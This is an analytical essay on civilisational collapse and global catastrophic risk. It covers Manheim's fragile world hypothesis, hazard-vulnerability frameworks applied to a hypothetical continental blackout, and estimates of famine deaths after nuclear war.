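Modern states do not clearly follow the premodern pattern. *Cliophysics*, a study of political change in African countries, found that in some countries the risk of regime change was high for new regimes, then lower, then high again, while other countries had different patterns. The study counted regime changes, which are far more frequent than the end of a state, so its results do not directly contradict Scheffer's, but they make it harder to treat ageing as a general law of politics.

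### Slower recovery and models of collapse

A system that is losing resilience often takes longer to recover from disturbances, and researchers can look for this slowing before a collapse. Scheffer and his colleagues point to the Pueblo societies, maize farmers in what is now the south-western United States. These societies went through crises around AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, and recovered more slowly each time. Early farmers in Europe showed a similar loss of resilience. These cases are closer to Tainter's idea of a society weakened by each shock. However, four crises are too few to establish a trend, and a drying climate could also slow recovery.

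Mathematical models can show whether a proposed mechanism would produce a collapse. The best-known example is World3, the model behind the 1972 report *The Limits to Growth*. It has 16 main variables, such as population, pollution and farmland, and 80 fixed parameters, and it runs from 1900 to 2100. In the standard run, which uses parameters fitted to historical data, industrial output peaks in the 21st century and then declines along with population. In a scenario with strong limits on pollution and population growth, output settles at a steady level. Roman reports that the standard run has matched later history well, but much of that history was growth, which a model without a collapse could also match.

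Other modellers simulate individual households. One group simulated the households of the Kayenta people of Long House Valley in Arizona and compared the results with the archaeological record. Roman warns that such models have so many adjustable settings that historians may learn little from fitting them to the record, because other settings might fit equally well.

Some simpler models may explain a collapse that did not happen. Brander and Taylor's model of Easter Island prompted many others, in which the islanders use up their resources and their population crashes. Kemp argues in an essay for Aeon that the islanders lived sustainably until colonialism and disease devastated them in the 19th century, leaving only 111 people by 1877.

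### Whether the collapses were so bad

Archaeologists often object that many famous collapses were partial, slow or good for ordinary people, and Easter Island is an extreme case. The Classic Maya decline lasted about three centuries, from AD 750 to 1050. Kemp puts the increase in mortality at 10% to 15%. Some cities emptied, but others flourished, and writing, trade and city life continued until after the Spanish arrived.

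Some accounts of collapse come from people who may have had reason to exaggerate it. After the Egyptian Old Kingdom fell, a provincial governor called Ankhtifi claimed that people in Upper Egypt were so hungry that they ate their children. He had recently taken office, and in the same text he praised his own achievements in the crisis. Archaeologists have found little convincing evidence of mass starvation, and the tombs of ordinary people became richer and more numerous. In Sumer, the end of the state may have freed peasants from forced labour, heavy taxes and crowded, disease-ridden cities.

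This does not mean that collapse was always good for the poor. Skeletons suggest that people grew taller after the Western Roman Empire fell, perhaps because they kept more of their food, or because disease spread less in a sparser population. Diets in the Roman period appear to have improved even as average height fell, so taller skeletons may not mean that people ate better. When trade broke down, regions that had specialised for a large market had to learn to produce other goods.

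If the objection is right that many supposed collapses were gradual changes of government, theorists of fragility have fewer real collapses to explain than they thought. If ordinary life continued, those states may have been fragile without their societies being fragile.

### From farming states to a world system

The main reason for caution in applying ancient cases to the present is that ordinary life might not continue so easily today. Kemp compares New York in 1977, when a blackout led to widespread looting and about 4,500 arrests, with New York in 1877, when hardly anyone would have noticed a loss of electricity. The comparison shows how much more people now depend on shared systems, but losing those systems does not necessarily lead to disorder. People in Spain and Portugal mostly stayed calm during the 2025 blackout.

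Villagers in the past could also move beyond the reach of a failing state, and neighbours could take over its land. A worldwide failure would leave few places unaffected. Modern states, however, have outside help that ancient ones lacked. Since decolonisation, failed states have usually formed new governments within some years, supported by foreign money and trade. Global connections therefore make the collapse of a single state less likely to last, but this depends on most other states being in good order.

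Scheffer, quoted by the University of Exeter, says modern societies cannot expect to be "immune to the mechanisms that drove the wax and wane of states". This is a reasonable warning about inequality, scarcity and exhausted reserves, but it does not make a 200-year lifespan a forecast for industrial civilisation. There is only one world system, no earlier one has run its course, and it relies on energy sources and scientific knowledge that no premodern state had.

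### The fragile world hypothesis

Manheim makes the argument about technology directly, starting from Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are mixed blessings, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis holds that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless humanity first leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition, a world with limited policing, weak global governance and people with widely different motives.

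Manheim argues in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that civilisation could collapse without inventing what Bostrom calls a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Beneficial and mixed technologies could be enough, because each useful technology adds to what the others depend on. Manheim proposes that if technological development continues indefinitely, fragility will increase until a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain. Unlike the danger Bostrom describes, which comes from what a new technology lets people do, this fragility can result from millions of sensible decisions to save money, so catching people with bad motives would not remove it.

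The hypothesis rests on three assumptions, and Manheim says that it fails if any one of them is false:

1. In at least one critical system, such as farming, transport or communications, new technology keeps increasing efficiency at the expense of resilience.
2. Economic growth does not produce such abundance that everyone can easily afford large safety margins.
3. Fragility is hard enough to detect that some failures come as a surprise.

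He adds three conditions for fragile systems to lead to the collapse of civilisation. People must be unable to return to simpler systems. Failures must be rare enough that society builds far beyond the safe level before it finds out. And failures must either spread from one system to another or strike many at once.

### Fifty inputs

Manheim's simplest model is a system that needs every one of its N inputs. If input i fails with probability F_i, independently of the others, the chance that the system fails is

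1 − ∏(1 − F_i)

The symbol ∏ means multiplying the terms for all the inputs, which gives the chance that none fails. Suppose a farm needs 50 inputs, from fuel to satellite positioning, and each has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

If every input has an independent backup that is equally reliable, an input and its backup fail together only once in 10,000 years on average, and the farm's risk falls to 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But if a tenth of failures hit an input and its backup together, perhaps because both run on the same software, each pair has a 0.1% chance of a shared failure. Separate failures that happen to coincide add only 0.9% × 0.9%, or about 0.008%. The farm's risk is then about 5%, ten times as high as with independent backups, and nearly all of it comes from shared causes.

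Under the formula, complex systems are not necessarily more fragile than simple ones, because each input can become more reliable as the number of inputs grows. Manheim describes an older farm that depended on a family, a blacksmith and draft animals. If each had a 5% chance of failing in a year, the farm's risk was about 14%. A modern farm with 50 inputs would be riskier if each had a 1% chance of failing, but safer if each had a 0.2% chance, which gives a total risk of about 10%. Whether fragility has increased therefore depends on how fast reliability has improved, and Manheim offers no measurements of that trend.

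His better argument is that modern farms depend on shared systems, so many can fail together. An old farm that lost its horse could borrow one from a neighbour, whose horse was probably healthy, but modern farms may all lose the same satellite signal at once. Even large companies can miss shared dependencies. Carmakers had tried to protect themselves by using several suppliers of metallic paint, but after the 2011 tsunami in Japan they discovered that all the suppliers bought a pigment from one factory. Research on manufacturing, health care and consumer goods firms found that 12% to 13% of their direct suppliers relied on the same suppliers further up the supply chain.

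The chip industry has similar bottlenecks. *Computing, Complexity and Degrowth* (Girard, Rio and Couillet, 2025) reports that the most advanced smartphone chips depend on a machine that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC leads their production. If ASML closed tomorrow, however, existing chips and chip-making machines would keep working. The shortage would build over years, giving governments and competitors time to respond. The harm from losing a shared system or supplier depends on how quickly the effects are felt as well as on how many people rely on it.

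### When the simpler way is gone

A society could survive the failure of a complex system by returning to the simpler one it replaced, but Manheim argues that the simpler one is often gone. Firms throw away old equipment, experienced workers retire, and factories scrap the production lines for older machines. A dairy farm that has moved its records from paper to a remote server may have no list of its supplies when the server fails, and may be unable to feed its cows.

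An earlier draft of *Systemic Fragility as a Vulnerable World* (Manheim, 2018) describes a hypothetical communications network that cannot restart because its systems for sending data and choosing routes each need the other to be working. Nobody noticed this because engineers set up the network before the two systems came to depend on each other. The engineers could restart it by mailing copies of the old software to every site, provided that the postal service and telephones did not also need the network.

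Power grids have much the same problem, but engineers knew about it and kept some plants that can restart without power from the grid. Losing a fallback is therefore partly a choice. Maintaining one costs money, and the people who could do so may have little reason to. Suppose a firm is worth $10 million and its failure would cost other people $90 million. A safeguard that removes a 1% risk of failure is worth $100,000 to the firm and $1 million to society, including the firm. If the safeguard costs $300,000, the firm will sensibly refuse to buy it.

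Girard and his co-authors use the term "ratchet effects" for barriers that make a technology harder to give up than to adopt. A person who stops using a smartphone, for example, still lives among institutions that expect everyone to have one. The researchers based their account on a literature review and deliberately excluded articles that accepted economic growth or the current digital model. The review can show how a ratchet might work, but not how common ratchets are compared with cases in which people gave up a technology without difficulty.

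Small failures draw attention and money to weaknesses, so Manheim worries that systems with few failures will keep growing more complex until a very large failure occurs. In the 2018 draft he calls this a "complexity overhang". By the time anyone notices, society may be four or five steps past the last safe design. This is possible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test, since frequent failures would suggest fragility and a society with few failures might be fragile too.

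### Where the assumptions are weakest

Fault-tolerant computing is the clearest counterexample to the first assumption. Computer components fail all the time, but users seldom notice because engineers store data on several disks and spread work across many machines. Manheim accepts that this can increase efficiency and resilience at the same time, but he replies that engineers design for the faults they expect and keep as few backups as possible, which leaves systems open to unexpected ones. In ecosystems, several different species can often do the same job, whereas a technical backup is usually a near copy of the original. The CrowdStrike outage fits his reply, since extra Windows computers running the same software would have crashed too.

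Still, the example shows that complexity does not necessarily make a system fragile. Manheim's argument requires only one critical system to become fragile, so its first assumption is easy to satisfy. But the argument then depends more heavily on its other conditions, because a single fragile system can bring down civilisation only if nothing can replace it and its failure spreads or lasts.

Whether the second assumption holds depends on what people do with greater wealth. The engineer Eric Drexler has described a future in which resources grow so much faster than demand that societies can easily maintain large safety margins. The economist Robin Hanson has described one in which simulated human minds compete so fiercely that no surplus remains. The evidence from past growth is mixed, because rich societies can afford larger reserves than poor ones, but many of their firms still cut inventories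 to save money.

Better tools could undermine the third assumption. Engineers can use simulations to search for hidden dependencies, and they can sometimes prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. Once they find a weakness, they can add a specific backup instead of keeping costly general reserves. Manheim points out that security flaws have often gone unnoticed for years. But his hypothesis concerns an indefinite future, and those oversights are weak evidence about what engineers will be able to find centuries from now.

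The words "indefinitely" and "almost certain" also need careful reading because, as with Perrow's accidents, any constant risk of collapse becomes a near certainty over enough time, even if fragility never increases. But if a risk of 0.1% a year halved every century, the chance of a collapse ever happening would be only about 18%. Continued technological development makes collapse inevitable only if people fail to keep reducing the risk. Manheim gives reasons to fear that they will fail but does not prove it.

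He also does not think that a collapse would easily lead to extinction. He writes in the 2018 draft that some self-sufficient group would probably survive even if food supplies failed almost completely. But he worries that shortages would develop gradually, giving desperate people time to find such groups and fight them for what they had.

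## How hazards and weaknesses combine into global catastrophe

Manheim focuses on weaknesses that build up over time, but even a fragile society needs something to set off its collapse. Early research on global catastrophe concentrated on listing possible triggers, such as asteroids, volcanic super-eruptions, pandemics and nuclear war, and tracing how each might kill a large part of humanity. Since 2015, several groups have published frameworks that describe how such events combine with weaknesses in the societies they strike. These frameworks are sets of connected concepts for organising research, and none gives a probability of catastrophe.

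A hypothetical blackout shows how the frameworks differ. Suppose a solar storm damages hundreds of high-voltage transformers in several neighbouring countries, leaving most of their 200 million inhabitants without mains electricity for four months. No blackout has been both this large and this long, so any account of its effects is speculative. But even if everyone in those countries died, the toll would be 2.5% of humanity, a quarter of the usual threshold for a global catastrophe. To pass that threshold, the blackout would also have to kill hundreds of millions of people in countries that still had electricity.

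### Why a list of hazards can mislead

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, broadly accept Bostrom's account of which outcomes would be existential, but they think researchers have studied too few of the ways to reach them. Most studies start from one event that could destroy humanity directly and fairly soon. Liu and colleagues agree that such an event would be enough, but argue that a society could also fail slowly, through several processes that each look too ordinary to appear on a list of existential risks. They call these slower failures "boring apocalypses".

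They worry that progress against one danger could give false reassurance. A government that pays for faster vaccine production may use that visible success as a reason to put off slower, more expensive reforms. Defeating pandemics would be a historic achievement, but it would do little lasting good if social strife or ecosystem collapse destroyed the society decades later.

A list of risks might have separate entries for solar storms and cyberattacks. Either could black out the same countries, and the number of deaths would depend heavily on stocks of fuel, clean water and spare transformers, which belong to neither entry. For reasons like this, Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues prefer to speak of a single global catastrophic risk with many contributors (*Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, 2025).

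Lists of hazards are still useful because people have to notice a danger before they can study how a society would respond to it. Some newer surveys also cover how hazards grow, as the title of the International Science Council's *Hazards with escalation potential* (2023) suggests.

### Four kinds of weakness

Liu and colleagues borrow a formula from disaster studies:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

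Liu and colleagues write that "a hazard is what kills us, and a vulnerability is how we die". Exposure connects the two. They also divide vulnerabilities into four types, three of which correspond to the legal concepts of omission, negligence and intention.

| Type of vulnerability | Where it comes from | Example from Liu and colleagues | Equivalent in the blackout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontological | Being human | People need food, water and air almost continuously | Nobody can wait four months for drinking water |
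| Passive (omission) | Nobody has put a defence in place | No deployed defence against asteroids | No stock of spare transformers |
| Active (negligence) | Existing structures create the weakness | Centralised electricity grids that are all built alike | The same storm damages every country's transformers |
| Intentional | Someone keeps the weakness for a purpose | Security flaws that intelligence services leave open in infrastructure software | Criminals use such a flaw to disrupt the repairs |

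Law and policy have more influence over the weaknesses further down the table. A parliament can't remove people's need for water, but it can require grid companies to keep spare transformers or forbid its intelligence service to leave security flaws open. Liu and colleagues also distinguish between weaknesses in equipment, institutions and culture. Public distrust of the authorities, for instance, is a cultural weakness that could lead people to ignore instructions about rationing or unsafe water.

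They divide exposure into the same four types. New Orleans is their example of exposure that people accept knowingly. After Hurricane Katrina, the US government spent billions of dollars rebuilding the city, although it would remain unsafe even with better defences. People had reasons of culture, history and livelihood to return. Similarly, a town may know it has no local source of electricity and decide that one would be too expensive.

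The four types are useful for finding steps that governments could have taken before the blackout. They are less useful for tracing what happens afterwards, because they do not put events in order or explain how the harm would reach other continents. The boundary between vulnerability and exposure is also unclear. Liu and colleagues count centralised grids as vulnerabilities but suggest that the internet and energy markets might be exposures. A cross-border grid could be either, since it can break down and can also carry a disturbance between countries.

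Remedies can also cause harm, which in medicine is called iatrogenesis. For example, countries might connect their electricity grids more closely so that they can help one another, but those connections could also let the next failure spread further.

### How a regional disaster could become global

Avin, Wintle and colleagues deal with the spread of harm more directly in *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (2018). They describe a scenario by its answers to three questions:

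- Which critical system fails? A critical system is one whose disturbance beyond some limit could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. Examples range from the processes inside living cells to food supplies, health care and utilities.
- How does the harm spread around the world? Winds and ocean currents can carry dust or toxins, while viruses, computer worms and ideas can make copies of themselves. Transport and communications networks can carry these copies much faster.
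- Why did people fail to prevent or limit it? The failure may lie with individuals, institutions or international bodies.

People might lack the technology to deflect a large asteroid. Dust from the impact would spread through the atmosphere, and the loss of sunlight could ruin the world's food supply. Volcanic super-eruptions and nuclear war could also block sunlight, so Avin and colleagues suggest that ways of producing food without sunlight may deserve more attention than they would get from people studying each danger separately.

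Suppose, for illustration, that each of these three events has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, and that each would cause a global famine. Preventing one of them would cut the annual chance of famine from about three in 1,000 to two in 1,000. A food programme that worked half the time would instead cut it to 1.5 in 1,000. Avin and colleagues caution that a measure that helps against several dangers is not necessarily the best choice, because its cost and its chance of working also matter.

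Avin and colleagues say that a long loss of water and electricity could do more harm than the disturbance that caused it, although a long blackout is not among the eight scenarios they classify. In such a blackout, utilities would stop first, followed by much of health care and the food supply. It is harder to see how the harm would spread, because a power failure normally goes no further than the grid. They make the same point about a regional crop failure, which would fall far short of a global catastrophe without some way of spreading.

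Disrupted trade is probably the most plausible route to global catastrophe. If the affected countries made a large share of the world's fertiliser, medicines or machine parts, people elsewhere could lose supplies they needed to live. Whether that could kill hundreds of millions of people depends on how much other countries could produce instead and how soon, so assessing the risk requires economics and agronomy as much as electrical engineering.

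In this scenario, prevention might fail partly because managers assumed that a severe storm would not come in their lifetimes, and because governments had never agreed how to share spare transformers. Avin and colleagues cite the Fukushima nuclear accident as a real example of institutional failure, because the authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry were also supposed to promote it.

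They classify their eight scenarios only by the first two questions, because the third would multiply the entries. A pandemic that follows poor monitoring of animal diseases calls for different measures from one that starts with a laboratory accident, and each could be divided again by who made the mistake. The classification shows which systems a disaster could damage, but not how badly or whether damage to one would make another worse.

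### Amplification and latent risk

Arnscheidt and colleagues divide the problem into hazards, vulnerability, amplification and latent risk. They picture the world as a ball resting in a valley. It rolls back after a small push, but a stronger push takes it over a ridge, and it then rolls into a much worse valley on its own. Vulnerability covers the height of the ridge, the steepness of the slope beyond it, and how bad things are at the bottom. Amplification is the roll downhill, which can also happen without a ridge, for instance when one hazard triggers another.

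The blackout example shows the difference between vulnerability and amplification more clearly. Dependence on imported fuel is a vulnerability that exists before the storm. Amplification occurs if neighbouring governments respond by banning fuel exports, which raises prices in countries the storm never touched. A plan that covered only transformers would not address these bans. Governments could also agree beforehand not to impose them.

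Latent risk is created now but becomes active only under later conditions. Arnscheidt and colleagues give the example of cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. If the spraying stopped suddenly, the temperature would rise rapidly. Nuclear reactors would be a latent risk in the blackout, because their fuel needs cooling even after they shut down, and the emergency pumps would eventually run out of diesel. Latent risk matters most after a collapse, when survivors may have to live with dangers that an intact society had kept under control.

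Arnscheidt and colleagues think three trends have made the world more vulnerable:

- Connections have multiplied. The number of air passengers doubled from two billion to four billion a year between 2000 and 2019, and trade in food has grown substantially.
- Diversity has fallen. The world relies increasingly on a few staple grains, and a small number of companies and countries dominate food production.
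- People depend more on advanced technology. Most of humanity now needs high-yield crops, industrial fertiliser and farm machinery to survive.

All three trends could make the blackout worse. Trade would carry shortages abroad, transformers of similar design could fail in the same storm, and farms without power would have few older methods to fall back on. But connections would also bring in food and repair crews, as they did in Puerto Rico. Arnscheidt and colleagues accept that the trends have large benefits and reduce the harm from smaller shocks, but suggest that they also raise the chance and severity of a global catastrophe. They do not measure by how much. The passenger figures show that the world is better connected, but not that this makes a global catastrophe more likely or more severe.

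Like Manheim, they trace these dangers to short-term gains from actions that make everyone else less safe, and add that no institution has both the power and the incentive to stop such actions. They acknowledge that calling this a property of the "global system" can hide the responsibility of particular people. In the blackout, for example, an identifiable person in charge of a budget would have decided not to buy spare transformers.

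### Slow stresses and sudden crises

The frameworks above barely address timing, though the same storm might do moderate damage in one decade and ruin a country in the next. In *Synchronous failure*, Homer-Dixon, Walker and colleagues (2015) try to explain why several systems can reach a dangerous state at the same moment. They describe three patterns, which usually occur together.

In a "long fuse big bang", stress builds slowly until a system changes suddenly. Overload occurs when

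stress ÷ coping capacity > 1

where coping capacity is a society's ability to keep its essential functions going under stress. The ratio can pass 1 because the stress grows or because the capacity shrinks. If a grid can cope with 10 units of stress and faces 8, the ratio is 0.8. Cutting its maintenance staff might lower its capacity to 7, and the ratio would rise to about 1.14 although the stress had not changed.

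In the "simultaneous stresses" pattern, two or more stresses act on one system at the same time. They may add up, so that 6 units of stress from high demand and 5 from old equipment overload a grid that can cope with 10. Or they may multiply, in which case each is necessary. An outbreak of an insect-borne disease, for example, needs both the germ and the insect. Removing either of two multiplying stresses therefore removes the danger, but when two stresses are additive, the one that remains may still be enough to cause an overload.

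The remaining pattern, a "ramifying cascade", is a sudden failure that spreads through a tightly coupled network. Homer-Dixon and colleagues think that the growing scale of human activity, faster and denser connections, and greater uniformity make all three patterns more common. They also worry that a crisis affecting most of the world would leave few unharmed societies to help the others rebuild.

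Homer-Dixon and colleagues take their main examples from 2008. Cheap credit had encouraged risky lending for years, and banks had become so closely connected that nobody could judge the danger well. Demand for oil was rising, older fields were declining, and there was little spare production capacity. The price of oil rose from $90 a barrel in January to nearly $150 in June. Homer-Dixon and colleagues propose that expensive petrol helped set off the financial crisis, because many American homeowners with risky mortgages had long drives to work and could no longer afford both the petrol and the mortgage. Defaults rose, securities based on the mortgages lost value, and the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September. Trade then collapsed, and oil fell below $50 by the end of the year. They acknowledge that researchers disagree about what triggered the crisis.

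Food prices nearly doubled between 2006 and the middle of 2008. High oil prices raised the cost of running farm machinery and making fertiliser, and encouraged farmers to grow crops for fuel. Many governments had run down their grain stocks because they believed world markets would always supply them. When several exporters, including India and Vietnam, banned sales abroad, prices rose further, and riots broke out in dozens of poor countries. But the higher prices also led farmers in the main wheat and maize exporting countries to produce 25% to 30% more the following year.

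Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2024) later simplified the account in *Global polycrisis*. In their model, a crisis begins when a fast trigger combines with slow stresses and pushes a system out of its equilibrium. The Cascade Institute's *Introduction to Polycrisis Analysis Guide* (2024) gives inequality and climate change as examples of stresses, and an assassination, a large bankruptcy or a storm as possible triggers. Stresses build over years or decades, so they are somewhat predictable. A polycrisis occurs when crises in several global systems become entangled and significantly damage humanity's prospects.

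Lawrence and colleagues identify three ways that crises in different systems can become connected, and the blackout could involve all of them:

- **Common stresses.** Years of high fuel prices leave both electricity companies and farmers short of money before the storm.
- **Domino effects.** The blackout stops fertiliser factories, and harvests fall in countries that import from them.
- **Feedbacks between systems.** Food shortages lead to unrest that closes ports, transformers arrive late, and the longer blackout makes the food shortages worse.

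In a domino effect, restoring the electricity would remove the cause, although it would not bring back the lost harvest. A feedback loop is harder to end, because unrest that had become self-sustaining would continue after the grid was repaired and could damage it again. Planners would therefore need to know whether the food shortage could prolong the blackout, as well as whether the blackout could cause a food shortage.

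This approach works less well for the start of the scenario. A sufficiently strong solar storm could destroy transformers even in a well-run grid where no stress had built up. The concept of a polycrisis also sets no minimum level of harm, so the 2008 crises can count as one even though they killed far less than 10% of humanity. A model that fits 2008 might describe only the early stages of a global catastrophe.

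### Whether the factors can be multiplied

Liu and colleagues' formula multiplies hazard, vulnerability and exposure, which have no agreed units. Scoring them does not solve the problem. Suppose experts rate hazard and vulnerability from 1 to 5, with equal exposure everywhere. Country A scores 1 for hazard and 5 for vulnerability, a product of 5, while country B scores 2 for each, a product of 4. If the experts relabel the same scale from 0 to 4, A's product becomes 0 and B's becomes 1, which reverses the ranking although neither country has changed.

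Liu and colleagues state in a note that the formula is not mathematically valid and only expresses how the three factors are related. Read that way, it implies that a hazard does little harm if it never meets a weakness, which is often true. It does not support more precise conclusions, such as that halving vulnerability would halve the risk.

In a narrower calculation, the factors can have units. Hazard is the annual chance of the storm, exposure is the number of people in its path, and vulnerability is the share of them who would die. If the chance is 0.5%, 200 million people are in the path and 1% of them would die, the expected toll is 0.005 × 200,000,000 × 0.01, or 10,000 deaths a year. This calculation is useful to an insurer but badly suited to global catastrophe. It gives the same answer for 10,000 certain deaths every year as for two million deaths once in 200 years, and it leaves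 out any harm that spreads abroad because it counts only people in the storm's path.

Another option is to multiply probabilities. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide the path to extinction into how a disaster starts, how it becomes global and how it reaches everyone. The corresponding defences are prevention, response and resilience. Suppose a certain kind of disaster has a 1% chance of starting in a given year, a 5% chance of becoming global once it starts, and a 1% chance of killing everyone once it is global. The annual chance of extinction is then 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.01, or one in 200,000. Multiplying is valid because each probability assumes that the previous stage has already happened, and halving any of the three would halve the result. But no global catastrophe of this kind has happened in modern times, so the last two numbers would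 be little more than guesses.

### Whether any outcome would count against a framework

A researcher could credit resilience if the countries in the scenario recovered within a month, or blame hidden vulnerability and amplification if they collapsed. A framework with enough categories can describe either outcome, so describing a disaster well is weak evidence that the framework is right.

Arnscheidt and colleagues reply that the value of a conceptual framework depends on its aims and how well it achieves them. They intend theirs to connect separate fields and structure research, and say it is not a complete causal model. This is a fair defence of a checklist. Avin and colleagues' questions, for example, drew attention to the food shortage that three very different disasters have in common, which is useful whether or not the classification can be tested. The defence does not justify citing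 a framework as evidence that a global catastrophe is likely.

Homer-Dixon and colleagues claim that crises are becoming more global, faster, and more likely to involve several systems, and they suggest testing this by compiling a list of crises over the past century. Their overload ratio is also testable, but only if someone measures stress and coping capacity separately and in advance. Otherwise, the only sign that stress exceeded capacity is that the system failed. Their two examples are a weak test because Homer-Dixon and colleagues chose both after the event. Both also happened in 2008 and involved the same oil market, and the researchers say the two could count as one crisis.

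They consider the objection that their framework is too pessimistic because crises have often led people to innovate and adapt. They answer that humanity is in a race between problems that are getting harder and an improving but uncertain ability to solve them, and that past societies often failed to use the opportunities crises gave them. This leaves the outcome uncertain, a weaker conclusion than their account of growing danger suggests. In the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *A new landscape of global crises* (2015), Carl Folke, a co-author, calls for more research on how energy, food, water, climate and finance are connected.

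The agreement among these frameworks is also weaker evidence than it looks. Thomas Homer-Dixon and Johan Rockström worked on both the 2015 and the 2024 papers about entangled crises. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge contributed to both Avin's and Arnscheidt's papers, and Liu and colleagues presented their ideas at a conference of the Cambridge centre where Avin worked. People who share colleagues and reading lists may reach similar conclusions without independently confirming them.

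### Hazards that resilience cannot stop

Some hazards would kill everyone no matter how well a society prepared. The usual example is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would make all known chemistry impossible. Liu and colleagues accept that vulnerability and exposure hardly matter in such cases, and that people can only try to prevent the event. Arnscheidt and colleagues treat vacuum decay as one of a few exceptions to their claim that the global system influences almost all catastrophic risk.

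It is reasonable to call these cases exceptions when discussing global catastrophe and collapse. Most commonly listed dangers would leave survivors, and how many would depend on food, medicine and cooperation. Even after a large asteroid impact, stored food and crops that grow in poor light could save people far from the impact. Which cases count as exceptions can also change, because a society that learned to produce food without sunlight could survive events that would have starved an earlier one.

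The reply is weaker for extinction. To kill everyone, a hazard must reach people on remote islands, in submarines and in stockpiled shelters, and ordinary resilience helps least against the few hazards that could. If most of the chance of extinction comes from such hazards, a researcher concerned only with extinction would be right to start from a list of them. In the blackout, by contrast, the loss of electricity would kill few people directly, so almost the entire death toll would depend on what people had stored, whom they could call on for help, and how long the repairs took.

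## When a collapse would be existential

In the hypothetical blackout, people in unharmed countries could send food and transformers. After a global collapse, few countries would be unharmed. Even then, the collapse would be existential only if the survivors died out or their descendants never rebuilt.

Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, picture civilisation as a line running through its whole possible future. A catastrophe makes the line drop, after which it may climb back, stay low or end. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also distinguishes how long a collapse lasts from whether people can recover from it. A society could stay much poorer for centuries and still recover, and it would not have to recreate today's institutions or machines.

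### A chain of probabilities

We can assign a probability to each step from collapse to permanent loss, assuming the earlier steps have happened. The numbers below are only illustrative.

| Step | Assumed chance |
|---|---|
| The world system collapses this century | 5% |
| The collapse lasts long enough to kill most people | 50% |
| The survivors lose industry and the knowledge to run it | 40% |
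| The survivors die out within a generation | 1% |
| If they survive, their descendants never rebuild | 1%, 10% or 50% |

The first three steps together have a chance of 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 1%. If x is the chance that the survivors die out within a generation and r is the chance that they otherwise recover, the chance of an existential catastrophe is

0.01 × [x + (1 − x)(1 − r)]

| Chance of recovery (r) | Chance of existential catastrophe | Share due to survivors dying out within a generation |
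|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 5,000 | 50% |
| 90% | 1 in 920 | 9% |
| 50% | 1 in 200 | 2% |

Being unsure whether the chance of recovery is 99% or 50% therefore makes the result uncertain by a factor of 25. Doubling x to 2% raises the result by only about 8% when the chance of recovery is 90%. The forum essay *Irrecoverable collapse* argues that if a collapse without recovery is nearly as bad as extinction and more likely, preventing it may deserve more effort.

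Greaves distinguishes definitions of existential catastrophe based on how things turn out (ex post) from those based on the prospects at the time (ex ante). A collapse with a 50% chance of recovery might count as existential under an ex ante definition even if people later rebuilt everything.

### How many people would die

The most detailed estimates of mass death concern famine after a nuclear war. Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it would spread around the world and block sunlight for years. In 2022 a team of climate and food scientists simulated the climate effects of six amounts of soot, then used the results to model four major crops and ocean fish. They calculated how many people each country could keep alive if international food trade stopped and people ate half the grain now fed to livestock.

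| Soot (million tonnes) | War | Killed by the bombs | Without food by the end of year two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | India and Pakistan, 100 weapons | 27 million | 255 million (4%) |
| 16 | India and Pakistan, 250 weapons | 52 million | 926 million (14%) |
| 47 | India and Pakistan, 500 weapons | 164 million | 2.5 billion (37%) |
| 150 | The United States and its allies against Russia, 4,400 weapons | 360 million | 5.3 billion (80%) |

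The percentages are shares of the 6.7 billion people who lived in the studied countries in 2010. Most of the deaths would occur far from the fighting. Famine alone would take every war in the table except the smallest past the 10% threshold for a global catastrophe.

Much of the toll depends on the assumption about trade. A war that produced 47 million tonnes of soot could starve 2.5 billion people, but in principle there would be enough food for everyone if countries shared it equally, wasted none at home and gave people all the grain now fed to livestock. With 150 million tonnes, food from crops would fall by about 90% within a few years, and sharing could not make up for that. The model leaves out the loss of fertiliser, fuel and roads, which would make hunger worse. The amounts of soot are also assumptions, and they depend on how many weapons hit cities and how the cities burn.

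Later work on single crops has produced broadly similar results. In *Simulating the unthinkable*, Mulhollem describes a maize model by a team led from Penn State University. In the model, the largest war cut the global harvest by about 80% and the smallest by about 7%.

A purely technical collapse would not reduce sunlight, so harvests would fall less than in a disaster that did. In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, Moersdorf and colleagues (2023) estimated how yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat would change if the world lost its electrical infrastructure and with it the production of fertiliser, pesticides and fuel. They fitted a statistical model to present yields in places that use different amounts of these inputs, then removed the inputs. Depending on the crop, modelled yields fell by 15% to 37% in the first year, while farmers rationed their remaining stocks, and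 by 35% to 48% once the stocks ran out. Some parts of Europe and the Americas lost up to 75%, while most African countries, whose farmers use fewer of these inputs, lost much less.

The method may understate the immediate damage, because farmers whose tractors have run out of fuel probably don't own oxen, unlike farmers who have always ploughed with them. Even so, half of today's harvest would feed billions of people if it could reach them. Moving it might be the harder problem, because the loss of fuel that cut the harvest would also stop the lorries.

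### Whether the survivors would die out

The largest war in the table would still leave about a billion people alive. Luisa Rodriguez asked in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause human extinction?* (2020) whether the survivors of such disasters would die out within about a generation. She considered three cases:

- Half of humanity dies, but buildings, roads and the climate are unharmed. She thinks extinction is exceedingly unlikely.
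- 90% die, with heavy damage to infrastructure and a nuclear winter. Extinction is very unlikely.
- 99.99% die, leaving 800,000 people in similar or worse conditions. Extinction is fairly unlikely.

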